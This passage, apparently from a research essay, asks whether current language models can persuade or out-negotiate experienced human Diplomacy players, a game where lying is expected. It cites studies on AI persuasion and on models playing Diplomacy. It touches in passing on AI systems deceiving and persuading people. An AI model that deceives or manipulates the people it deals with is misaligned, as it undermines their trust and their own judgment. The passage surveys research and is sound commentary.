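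Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders and listeners were strangers, and that experienced negotiators might do better against the models. Good Diplomacy players are experienced negotiators, and they expect other players to lie to them.

Games between people and current models would be the obvious test, but no research paper from 2026 seems to report any with full negotiation, or any human ratings of such a model as an ally. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a Diplomacy variant set among the warring states of ancient China, but the model played all seven states. Dharna and colleagues (2026) published expert players' recollections, but these concern CICERO and Diplodocus, not current models.
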